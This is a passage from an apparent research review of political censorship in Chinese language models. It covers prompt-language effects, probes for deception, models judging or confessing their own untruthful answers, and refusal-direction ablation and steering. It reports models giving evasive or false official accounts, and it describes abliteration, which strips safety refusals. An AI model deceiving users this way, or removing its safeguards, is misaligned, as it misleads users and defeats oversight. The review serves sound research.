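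Asking in English helped less with the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B refused as often in English as in Chinese (6.2%), and Qwen3-8B refused half as often in English (12.5%). The two small Qwen3.5 models refused nothing in either language, and Frank classes their answers as steered in both.

### Requests for help in Chinese

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested requests for political help, not factual questions, so it can't show whether asking in another language recovers a suppressed fact. But it does show that language changes how a model avoids a request. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, using only the Chinese-developed models, their preliminary coding classed 23.0% of the answers to political requests as deflections, such as pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified replies. In English, the figure was 2.2%.

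In English, these models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about a foreign democracy. In Chinese the gap was 42.4 points smaller, at about 20. Part of the drop occurred because deflections did not count as explicit refusals. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the Chinese gap widened but remained smaller than the English one. The effect of asking for help to organise others was similar in both languages, at 29.2 points in Chinese and 27.1 in English.

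The models singled out China less strongly in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese input simply turned the censorship on. They may have become more willing to help with requests about China or more reluctant to help with requests about other countries, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. The researchers also did not repeat this experiment in Chinese with American models, so there is no baseline for how changing the language affects a model without censorship training.

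### What Chinese training text contains

*State media control influences large language models* provides the best evidence that text alone can make a model's answers differ by language. Waight and colleagues looked for state-directed text in CulturaX, a dataset of scraped web pages. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long runs of words with any of them.

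The matching documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24.0% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect a lot of it.

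This is a minimum estimate of state influence, because it covers only two sources. It also leaves out the effect of deleting critical posts, which makes the official account more prominent in what remains.

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and from each pair picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time, so the Chinese answers were not more positive in general.

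With a language model as the judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These are old models, but the researchers report replicating the audit with the newest ones available when the article appeared in 2026.

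The OpenAI and Anthropic models favoured Beijing more in Chinese, although neither company trained them to satisfy Chinese censors. A difference between languages is therefore not enough to show that a Chinese model was trained to evade questions. In the same team's training experiment, scripted news shifted a model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese, which supports this reading.

Chinese text could be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control, such as national pride, but two further results make the state's role more plausible. Several models also wrote more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. National pride would not obviously explain this, whereas friendly coverage of Russia and North Korea in state media might. The researchers also tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least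 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways.

The audit's 88.2% figure also measures only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. An answer can be slightly more favourable to the Communist Party and still state every relevant fact, so the audit explains a change of tone better than a refusal or a denial. Training on Chinese text does not seem to be enough to make a model refuse Pan and Xu's questions, since American models hardly ever refused them in Chinese.

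### Two scripts for one language

Chinese and English differ in grammar and word associations as well as in the source of their text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt avoided most of the differences in grammar and associations by comparing Chinese written in Simplified and Traditional characters. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both, but many characters have different computer codes, so a model can tell the two apart.

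The researchers asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and the names of 500 political prisoners, and added 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They sent each prompt ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs described their language, music and festivals and ended by mentioning some tension with the Han majority. Its answer in Traditional Chinese described mass detention and called the government's policy genocide.

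To measure such differences, they trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. When they applied it to the models' answers to Chinese prompts, it flagged significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as resembling censored text for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. For Llama, the difference also appeared on the ordinary nouns, so it may have had little to do with censorship. For the two Claude models, the classifier flagged almost no Simplified answers but a substantial share of Traditional ones.

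Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but that is a generous reading. They used four measures under two prompting conditions, so each model had eight chances to show a difference, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also counted a difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence, although five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters. The results for GPT-4o and the Gemini models are consistent with mainland text influencing answers, but the bias is less uniform than the paper's main finding implies.

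They also asked the questions in English and told the models to reply in one of the two scripts. They report that this reduced the bias in most models without removing it. However, six models showed a difference in how opinionated their answers were under English prompts, compared with four under Chinese prompts. The language of the reply therefore seems to matter as well as the language of the question, so an auditor who translates only the question may not avoid the bias.

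### Four models on 60 issues

Neither of those studies included a Chinese model. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested two American and two Chinese models in both languages, so their results can show whether language affects the Chinese models more. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, such as China's control over Tibet and the American approach to gun violence. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, each with three framings, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model across the two languages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the stance of each reply, and its labels agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 500.

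Each cell gives the share of replies in English, then in Chinese. "Critical" combines wholly and mostly critical replies.

| Model | China issues: wholly favourable | US issues: wholly favourable | US issues: critical | China issues: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% → 22.1% | 10.2% → 18.5% | 10.5% → 8.1% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% → 16.7% | 10.7% → 15.8% | 17.8% → 16.3% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
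| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% → 30.2% | 6.1% → 11.1% | 19.2% → 30.2% | 0.5% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% → 29.5% | 4.1% → 9.2% | 19.0% → 30.4% | 1.7% → 5.3% |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese. They also produced more wholly favourable text about American issues in Chinese, so part of the shift is a general effect of writing in that language. Subtracting the rise on American issues from the rise on Chinese ones leaves about 8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Llama, compared with 14 for DeepSeek and 18 for Qwen. The Chinese models therefore share part of their shift with the American models, and the rest is particular to them.

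The remainder need not come from censorship training. Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text, which would also strengthen language-specific learning. The replies about the United States suggest that this happened. In Chinese, the two Chinese models became about 11 points more critical of the United States, while the American models became slightly less critical. Chinese news contains plenty of such criticism, whereas China's safety standards give developers no obvious reason to train for it.

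The refusals are harder to attribute to the training text. When the language changed to Chinese, refusals on Chinese issues rose by three to four percentage points for DeepSeek and Qwen but hardly changed for the American models. Each figure is based on 9,000 prompts, so chance is an unlikely cause. A trained refusal policy that applies more strongly in Chinese would produce this pattern, but the refusal rates are low and the comparison covers only two Chinese and two American models.

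Across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger found that language changed the mix of stances slightly more than the developer's country did. On a scale where 0 means two sets of replies have the same mix, the average difference was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. They treat the effect of the developer's country as descriptive because they could not separate it from differences in training data. Their labels record stance and refusal, not accuracy, so a favourable reply did not necessarily suppress any facts.

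### Telling a policy from a difference in text

The cleanest comparison would be to ask one model the same questions in both languages, before and after post-training. If the model already denied an event in Chinese before post-training, the pretraining text would be the cause. If it first described the event correctly in Chinese and denied it only after post-training, post-training would be the cause. Frank's two Zhipu models come closest to this comparison, but only if they were pretrained on the same text.

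Researchers could also vary the language of the question and the language of the answer separately, as Ahmed and colleagues did with American models. If a Chinese model evades a question asked in Chinese but states the fact in Chinese when asked in English, a policy triggered by the question's language would explain the evasion better than a lack of Chinese training text. Questions about obscure but harmless events would serve as a control by showing how often the model loses a fact just because the language changes.

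Asking in another language recovers facts only if the model is less evasive in that language. English doesn't weaken DeepSeek-R1's evasion enough, since the model gave stock pro-government passages in response to English questions in Naseh and colleagues' study. The Chinese models that Pan and Xu studied refused only somewhat less in English than in Chinese. Comparing the small Qwen3.5 models' English and Chinese answers would reveal no contradiction.

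Asking in another language can also fail because little text in that language covers the topic. English text covers Tiananmen at length, but it may contain little about a protest in a county town that only local people described online. A model that can't answer a question about that protest in English may still have learned about it from Chinese text. In that case the auditor has to use another method in Chinese, such as prefilling.

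## Do the models register internally that their censored answers are false?

A model that has just denied a fact can state it when the prompt is changed, so the fact must be in its weights. What happens inside the model while it writes the denial is less clear. If its internal state marks the answer as false, the answer looks more like a lie. If not, the model may have learned two accounts of the event and given the one that fit the question.

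Researchers look for signs that a model registers an answer as false by using probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from the model's internal activity. A probe might detect that a subject is politically sensitive or that a statement is false. Only the second kind can help show whether a model is lying, because a question about the killings of June 1989 is sensitive whether the model describes them or denies them.

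### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe treats this list as a vector **h** and calculates a score:

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list **w**, adds up the products and adds a constant *b* to get a score. If the score is above a threshold, the probe puts the text in one class, such as "sensitive". Otherwise, it puts the text in the other class. The researcher fits **w** and *b* to labelled examples without changing the language model.

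Frank found the weights by ridge regression, a standard method:

**w** = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

X contains one row of activations for each prompt, and **y** contains the labels, 1 for a sensitive prompt and 0 for a control. I is the identity matrix, and λ, which Frank set to 1, discourages very large weights.

He used 24 prompts on six sensitive topics and matched each with a control on a subject unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party. He recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. His probe can therefore detect properties of the question but not whether the answer is false.

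### Why perfect accuracy can mean nothing

Frank's probe sorted all 48 prompts correctly in all nine models, at every layer he tested. He also trained the same kind of classifier to separate questions about food from questions about technology, science from history, and geography from music, and these classifiers were perfect too. The probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the models have a special representation of politically sensitive subjects.

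He then shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels at random 200 times. From the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, the classifier still sorted its training prompts perfectly by the shuffled labels. It has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 48 labels to match, so it can fit almost any set of labels.

A probe is informative only if it works on prompts it was not trained on. When Frank trained probes on five sixths of the prompts and tested them on the rest, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy with the true labels was between 73% and 100%, depending on the model.

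In a harder test, Frank left out one topic at a time, for example training the probe on five topics and testing it on questions about Xinjiang. Average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% for the eight models in this test. Frank gives no result for shuffled labels here, but it should again be close to 50%. It might be slightly higher, because he chose each model's best layer after seeing the results. That choice made little difference for six of the models. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged only 78.8% across the middle and later layers. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the figures were 99.0% and 83.3%.

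The models' best scores differ too little to interpret, since the lowest scores reflect only three or four misclassified prompts. Frank suggests that reasoning training sharpened the representation in GLM-Z1, which scored 100%, but the evidence is a difference of about four prompts.

The test shows that the models represent something common to questions about Tibet, Xinjiang and Tiananmen. Frank interprets this as political sensitivity, but a probe that had learned to recognise Chinese politics in general would score just as well. Harmless questions about Chinese politics would have been a better control.

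A high probe score is not a sign of censorship. Phi-4-mini, an American model, scored 99.0%. Frank reports that Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, represents the topic but refused none of his English prompts and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. He describes this as detection without censorship, but his evidence does not establish that Yi is uncensored. He reports no steering scores for Yi, and his results for Qwen show that a model can refuse nothing and still follow the official account.

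### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Researchers have to compare answers rather than questions to find out whether a model distinguishes true answers from false ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compares answers that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave to its test questions under ordinary questioning.

Casademunt and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, stated more than half of the listed facts and contradicted none. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or lower for honesty and stated no more than half of the facts. They left out answers that met neither definition. The "untruthful" label therefore also covers vague and incomplete answers that contain no false statement.

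The researchers tried two ways of asking the model about its answer. In the first, which they call classification, they presented the answer as another model's work. They told the model that the user was testing that other model for lies, bias and evasion, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the second, called confession, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether it had made "any factually inaccurate or biased statements" in its last response.

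The table also includes a probe and an uncensored judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers that a method flags and the share of truthful answers that it doesn't flag. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | 32B: untruthful flagged | 32B: truthful flagged | 32B: balanced accuracy | 8B: untruthful flagged | 8B: truthful flagged | 8B: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
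| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Classification | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did, though the comparison probably favours GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts. The smaller model flagged nearly all of its untruthful answers as untruthful, but also 29.0% of its truthful ones, and its balanced accuracy was 13 points below GPT-4.1-mini's. The overall pattern held under stricter and looser definitions of "truthful".

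These results are hard to explain if the models lack the facts or have fully absorbed the official account. A model that had learned only that the government protects Uyghur culture should approve an answer that says so.

However, a model might also recognise an untruthful answer by its style. Many of the false answers use stock phrases, such as saying that the Chinese government "has always been committed to" protecting some group. A model could learn from ordinary text that such phrases are typical of propaganda, and the classification prompt tells it to look for bias and evasion. It could then reject the answer without knowing the facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the model true statements in official language and false ones in neutral language, but the paper reports no such test.

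Classification also happens after the answer is complete. People often notice mistakes when they reread their own work, which does not mean they were lying when they wrote it.

### Why confession failed on the smaller model

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported a fault in 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy of 34.4% is well below chance, so an auditor would have judged its answers more accurately by reversing its reports.

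The reported percentages fit a total of only 31 truthful answers, of which the model disowned 16, so the 51.6% figure is imprecise. But the gap between the two rates is more than three times the margin of error, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Lack of knowledge does not explain this either, because the model flagged 95.5% of the same untruthful answers when they seemed to come from another model. Casademunt and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

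One factor may be that the confession question is narrower than the classification question. It asks about inaccurate and biased statements but not evasion, so a model that gave a vague answer without errors could correctly answer no. But about 45% of the smaller model's answers contradicted at least one listed fact, so if it had reported accurately, it would have confessed much more often. The narrower scope also doesn't explain why it confessed more often after truthful answers.

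More plausibly, the follow-up question leaves the model in the role that its censorship training shaped, where the model may still judge answers by the official account. It would then defend an answer that praised the government's policy in Tibet and call a frank one biased, which would account for both rates. Reading the replies could test this explanation. If it is right, the model would be retracting true statements about China after its truthful answers.

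Further training on honesty examples unrelated to China raised the smaller model's balanced accuracy at confession from 34.4% to 63.1%. Asked about the original answers, it then confessed to 76.1% of the untruthful ones, but also wrongly confessed to 50.0% of the truthful ones. The same kind of training lowered Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 61.1%, because the share of truthful answers it wrongly confessed to rose from 27.0% to 55.1%. Its rate of confession to untruthful answers hardly changed, so an auditor who counted only those confessions would have missed the decline.

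### A probe that never saw a false sentence

A model's judgement of its own answers is still behaviour, and the training that shapes the answers could also shape the judgement. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's activations directly.

Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on 306 pairs of short exchanges unrelated to Chinese politics. In each pair, the assistant made the same true statement, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The user had told it to give accurate information in one version and false information in the other. The researchers trained the probe to tell the two versions apart using the activations from the assistant's statement.

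They then applied the probe to the models' answers about China. Its balanced accuracy was about the same as classification's for the smaller model (82.7%) and clearly worse for Qwen3-32B (71.3%). The researchers conclude that censored models represent whether their statements are true. *Telling FIBS* also reports that probes can detect deception in prominent open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure.

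The result is notable because the probe's training examples mentioned neither China nor censorship. But they also contained no false statements. The examples labelled "deceptive" were true sentences that followed an instruction to mislead, so the probe could have learned to recognise the instruction. If so, it may work on censored answers because a model that follows censorship training is in a similar state to one that a user has told to lie, or just because their answers share a tone.

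### How the researchers chose the probe

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads and how its training examples are worded. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the wording of the instruction accounts for most of a probe's performance, so Casademunt and colleagues tried ten pairs of instructions, each at every layer. They kept the combination that did best on three evaluation sets: role-playing scenarios, true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the models' answers to the ten development questions about China.

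The researchers chose the layer and the wording partly by looking at censored answers. The 90 test questions played no part in this choice, so it did not directly inflate the figures in the table. But it does weaken the claim that the probe came from unrelated data, which is true only of the examples that set its weights.

Even the winning combinations had a poor AUROC on two of the three sets. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

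| Evaluation set | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| Ten development questions about China | 0.553 | 0.555 |

A coding error is an unlikely cause, since the researchers first reproduced an earlier result on a Llama model and reached 0.963 on the role-playing scenarios. On TruthfulQA, the probe could barely distinguish correct answers to everyday questions from incorrect ones, so it is not a general detector of false sentences. It may still detect an intention to mislead, since the model had not chosen to give the incorrect answers in that set.

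The scores on the development questions are harder to reconcile with the test results. On the test questions, the probe flagged 68.7% of the smaller model's untruthful answers and only 3.2% of its truthful ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.66. The smaller model's AUROC of 0.555 on the development questions may be mostly noise, because it gave very few truthful answers to them. But the 3.2% is also uncertain, because it appears to represent one answer out of 31.

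### What else the probe might be reading

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how a probe can learn the wrong property. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

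Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model, from Google's open-weight family, until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on the model's conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on its conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The first probe's result is what one would expect if it was tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

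Casademunt and colleagues' training pairs have a similar ambiguity, because the instruction to mislead and the label "deceptive" always occur together. Training on both true and false statements under each instruction would separate the two. Jayabahu's game also shows that a poorly chosen probe can fail even when the model represents the truth clearly, so the probe's weaker result on Qwen3-32B may not mean that the model represents the truth less clearly. The parallel is limited because Jayabahu's model could read the secret value in its prompt, whereas a model asked about 1989 has to recall the facts from its weights.

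Probes may also respond to tone. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published probes of the kind that Casademunt and colleagues imitated, using text that contained falsehoods but no attempt to deceive. In these examples the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, playing a medieval peasant, or translating a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often flagged the examples as deceptive. Repeating an official formula about Tibet is quite like reciting a line, so a probe could flag it whether or not the model represents the formula as false.

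The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that the probe responds to something besides falsehood. Casademunt and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies to everyday requests. They appear to have used the same threshold on the answers about China, and if so, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 43.0%. Some feature of truthful answers about persecution and protest evidently raises the score. It could be the sensitive subject, in which case this probe partly measures the same thing as Frank's.

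Censored answers contain many sentences that are hard to call true or false, such as ones about the government's firm commitment to the people's welfare. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that were neither true nor false, and found that probes limited to those two labels often classified them confidently as one or the other.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle (2025)* found that superficially rewording statements makes both probes and a model's own judgement less accurate, and that the model's own judgement deteriorates faster. Casademunt and colleagues had models judge answers that the models had written themselves, in their usual style, so the models might be less accurate on the same claims in unfamiliar words.

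Comparing true and false answers to the same question would best rule out subject and tone as explanations for the methods' accuracy. Qwen3-32B often gives both when asked repeatedly, so this comparison is possible. But the published accuracies pool all the questions, so a method could score well partly by detecting which questions usually get censored answers.

### Looking for the missing fact

A trace of the withheld fact in the model's activations would be more direct evidence. Casademunt and colleagues searched for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features. Researchers label each feature by examining the text that activates it. The team excluded text about sensitive Chinese subjects from this step to avoid giving the answers away.

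They then restated each question as the opening of a reply and looked for features that were unusually active. A question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests and awareness campaigns activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. The question did not mention leaflets, but they are an obvious thing to associate with any protest campaign. Most of the other active features reflected words already in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that the method was effective at recovering suppressed facts.

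## What do the models say once the censorship is edited or trained out?

Searching a model's activations for withheld facts has turned up little. Researchers can also alter the model so that it stops evading, either by removing a pattern from its activations or weights or by retraining it on new examples, and then ask the question again. If neither the edit nor the examples contain facts about China, any such facts in the new answers must already have been in the weights. However, the altered model is no longer the one its developer released, and the change may have affected more than the censorship.

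### Finding and removing a direction

To find a direction, researchers record the model's activations at one layer for two groups of prompts, such as questions about Chinese politics and questions about other subjects. They average each group and subtract one average from the other:

**v** = (mean activation on sensitive prompts) − (mean activation on control prompts)

Averaging cancels out much of what varies from prompt to prompt and leaves what separates the two groups. Dividing **v** by its length gives a direction of length 1, written **v̂**. For any later activation **h**, the product **h** · **v̂** measures how far **h** extends along that direction. Ablation subtracts this part:

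**h′** = **h** − α(**h** · **v̂**)**v̂**

The number α sets the strength of the edit, which multiplies the part of **h** along **v̂** by (1 − α) and leaves the rest unchanged. At α = 1 the edit removes that part, and higher values overshoot and reverse its sign. An activation that measures 3 along the direction measures 0 after an edit with α = 1, −3 with α = 2 and −21 with α = 8. In a related technique called steering, researchers add or subtract a chosen multiple of the direction to push the model one way or the other.

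Researchers can also permanently edit the weights so the model can no longer use the direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that erasing a single direction, found by comparing harmful and harmless requests, largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful instructions. Hobbyists now publish many open-weight models with this edit, which they call abliteration.

The prompts determine what the direction represents. Comparing harmful with harmless requests should yield something close to refusal, but comparing questions about Tiananmen with questions about unrelated events yields every difference between the two groups, including the subject itself.

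### Making the distilled models reason again

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) looked for directions based on the model's behavior rather than the prompt's subject. They began with refusals of harmful requests in eight ordinary chat models. For each prompt, they sampled the first 15 tokens of several replies and used typical phrases to score each reply from −1 (complies) to 1 (refuses). They gave prompts with stronger scores more weight in the averages. Steering against the resulting direction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing one set of harmful requests from 91% to 6%.

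They then turned to three of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, all based on Qwen models. They gave each one 1,455 prompts that other researchers had collected as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party:

| Distilled model | Refused | Skipped its reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

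On harmless prompts, the models skipped their reasoning at most 3% of the time. On sensitive prompts, almost every refusal came without reasoning. Another 33% to 44% of replies skipped the reasoning but didn't refuse, and the published examples of such replies follow the Chinese government's account.

These rates are far above the 0.15% to 0.30% that Naseh and colleagues found in R1's distilled models. A line break might explain part of the gap. DeepSeek recommends starting the model's reply with the marker that opens the reasoning section, followed by a line break, which makes the model reason. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break, so the model could still close the section at once. If Naseh and colleagues' software added the line break, it may have switched off much of the censorship they were trying to measure. The two teams also used different prompts.

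Cyberey and Evans used the same detail to measure thought suppression. After the opening marker, a double line break means the model is about to close the section, and a single one means it is about to reason. They subtracted the probability of the single break from that of the double break and used the result to weight the activations. To steer the 7B model, they first removed the activations' component along the direction, then added the direction multiplied by λ. With λ = 0, the model was about equally likely to reason or not. Negative values made it reason, and positive values made it stop.

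When Cyberey and Evans asked the unedited 7B model what happened in China on 4 June 1989, it skipped its reasoning and refused. With λ at −1.6, it described demonstrations by students and workers, a violent government response that included tanks, and "tragic casualties". The steering vector contains no account of 1989, so this information came from the weights. But the model said the protests began on 4 June, although they had begun in April, and it did not mention soldiers shooting at the crowds.

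Another example shows that a model can abandon the official account without becoming accurate. The researchers asked for arguments to persuade the world that Taiwan should break from China. At λ = −0.5, the model reasoned at length but still called Taiwan an integral part of China. At −1.5, it argued for independence and claimed in its reasoning that Taiwan had gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. In fact, Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations that year. Cyberey and Evans present the answer as a success, but a model pushed away from one position may simply adopt the opposite one.

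Restoring the reasoning also did not always produce an answer. At λ = −1.5, the model reasoned about a request for code words that would let critics of Xi Jinping get past online censors, then refused. Cyberey and Evans measured how steering changed the probability of reasoning across about 2,200 prompts, but give only examples of the steered political answers. Their results show that the 7B model has some suppressed knowledge, but not how much or how reliably steering brings it out.

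### Frank's edits to four models

Frank found a "political direction" by comparing the sensitive and control prompts from his probe experiment, then removed it from four small models. He reports that three of them (GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini) then answered accurately.

The results are much weaker than that. Frank had people code 96 replies, 32 for each condition in the table. The last column is for a "safety direction", which he found by comparing harmful with harmless requests. The counts follow from the percentages he reports. One unedited reply fell outside the table's categories.

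| Reply | No edit | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or confused | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the political direction raised the number of accurate replies from 15 to 17 (46.9% to 53.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four replies were still evasive. Accurate and partly factual replies together rose from 20 to 24 with the political direction removed, and to 25 with the safety direction removed. This test therefore shows no special connection between the political direction and truthful answers.

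There was also little censorship to remove. Phi-4-mini comes from an American company, and GLM-4-9B had answered most of Frank's Chinese-language questions accurately without any edit. The table pools the models, so a real improvement in DeepSeek-R1-7B might not show.

Frank's other main measure is refusal. He reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, whereas removing a sentiment, formality or random direction did not. But DeepSeek-R1-7B had refused only 2 of 48 prompts before the edit, and Phi-4-mini only 3. Removing one of the unrelated directions changed the number of refusals by as many as two in DeepSeek-R1-7B and four in Phi-4-mini. The evidence is better for Qwen3-8B, which had refused about 17 of 72 prompts, because removing an unrelated direction never changed that number by more than two.

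Even in Qwen3-8B, the effect depended on which prompts were used to find the direction. Removing a direction found with questions about Tiananmen alone stopped nearly all refusals on that topic. Removing one found with questions on eight topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Qwen3-8B's political direction also did not carry over to GLM-4-9B, where refusals went from five to four out of 48 when Frank removed it.

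### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

With its political direction removed, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave wrong answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party in the 1950s. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were garbled and 14% lost the topic. Only 1% were accurate. In his text, Frank gives a combined figure of 72% for wrong events and dates, but the two figures in his table add up to 59%.

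Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that triggers censorship, so an edit that removes one removes the other. The main evidence is that the same model never described the wrong event when its safety direction was removed instead, which makes it unlikely that just any edit would cause it to replace Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. However, 35% of the replies after the safety edit were refusals, 23% were evasive and none were fully accurate.

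A simpler explanation is that the edit was too strong. Removing the political direction exactly requires α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20, so every edit he tried reversed the direction, by up to 19 times its original size. The direction points from the control prompts towards the prompts about Chinese politics, so reversing it pushes the model towards events elsewhere. A model asked about a historical tragedy while being pushed strongly away from China might well describe Pearl Harbor. The garbled replies also suggest that the edit damaged the model, and Frank notes that the text became less coherent at α = 20.

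Both explanations could be partly right. The direction came from a difference in subject, so it probably carries information about the subject in any model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the test at α = 1 and reporting the errors at each strength. They could also remove a direction for an uncensored subject, such as French history, at the same strengths. If the model then placed the French Revolution in another country, the substitutions would have little to do with censorship. Frank's irrelevant directions can't test this because none of them represents a subject.

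He also ran a check on Qwen3-8B, using one set of prompts to choose the edit's strength and another to measure its effect. The edited model refused almost none of the test prompts, but the unedited model had refused none, so the check could not show that the edit removes refusals.

The wrong answers therefore do not show that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts. They show only that this edit failed to bring them out.

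### Editing and retraining the Qwen models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* has the best numbers on recovered facts. It tested three alterations to the models on the same 90 questions it used to test prompting methods.

For refusal ablation, Casademunt and colleagues used published versions of the two Qwen models with the refusal direction already removed. The publisher had lightly retrained these versions after the removal to repair any damage.

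For honesty steering, the researchers reused the example pairs they had trained their probe on, in which the user tells the model to be accurate or to mislead. They averaged the activations for each instruction, took the difference and added it to the model's activations as it answered. They kept the steering fairly weak because stronger steering noticeably degraded the text.

Honesty fine-tuning used conversations unrelated to the sensitive questions. In some, the model replied honestly despite a system prompt encouraging it to deceive. In others, it admitted that it had deceived the user earlier in the conversation. The training used only the honest replies as examples to imitate.

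The columns are the same as for the prompting methods.

| Method | 32B: single | 32B: contradicted | 32B: pooled | 8B: single | 8B: contradicted | 8B: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 44.9% | 36.6% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 45.4% | 26.5% |
| Refusal ablation | 61.2% | 23.4% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 57.8% | 42.5% |
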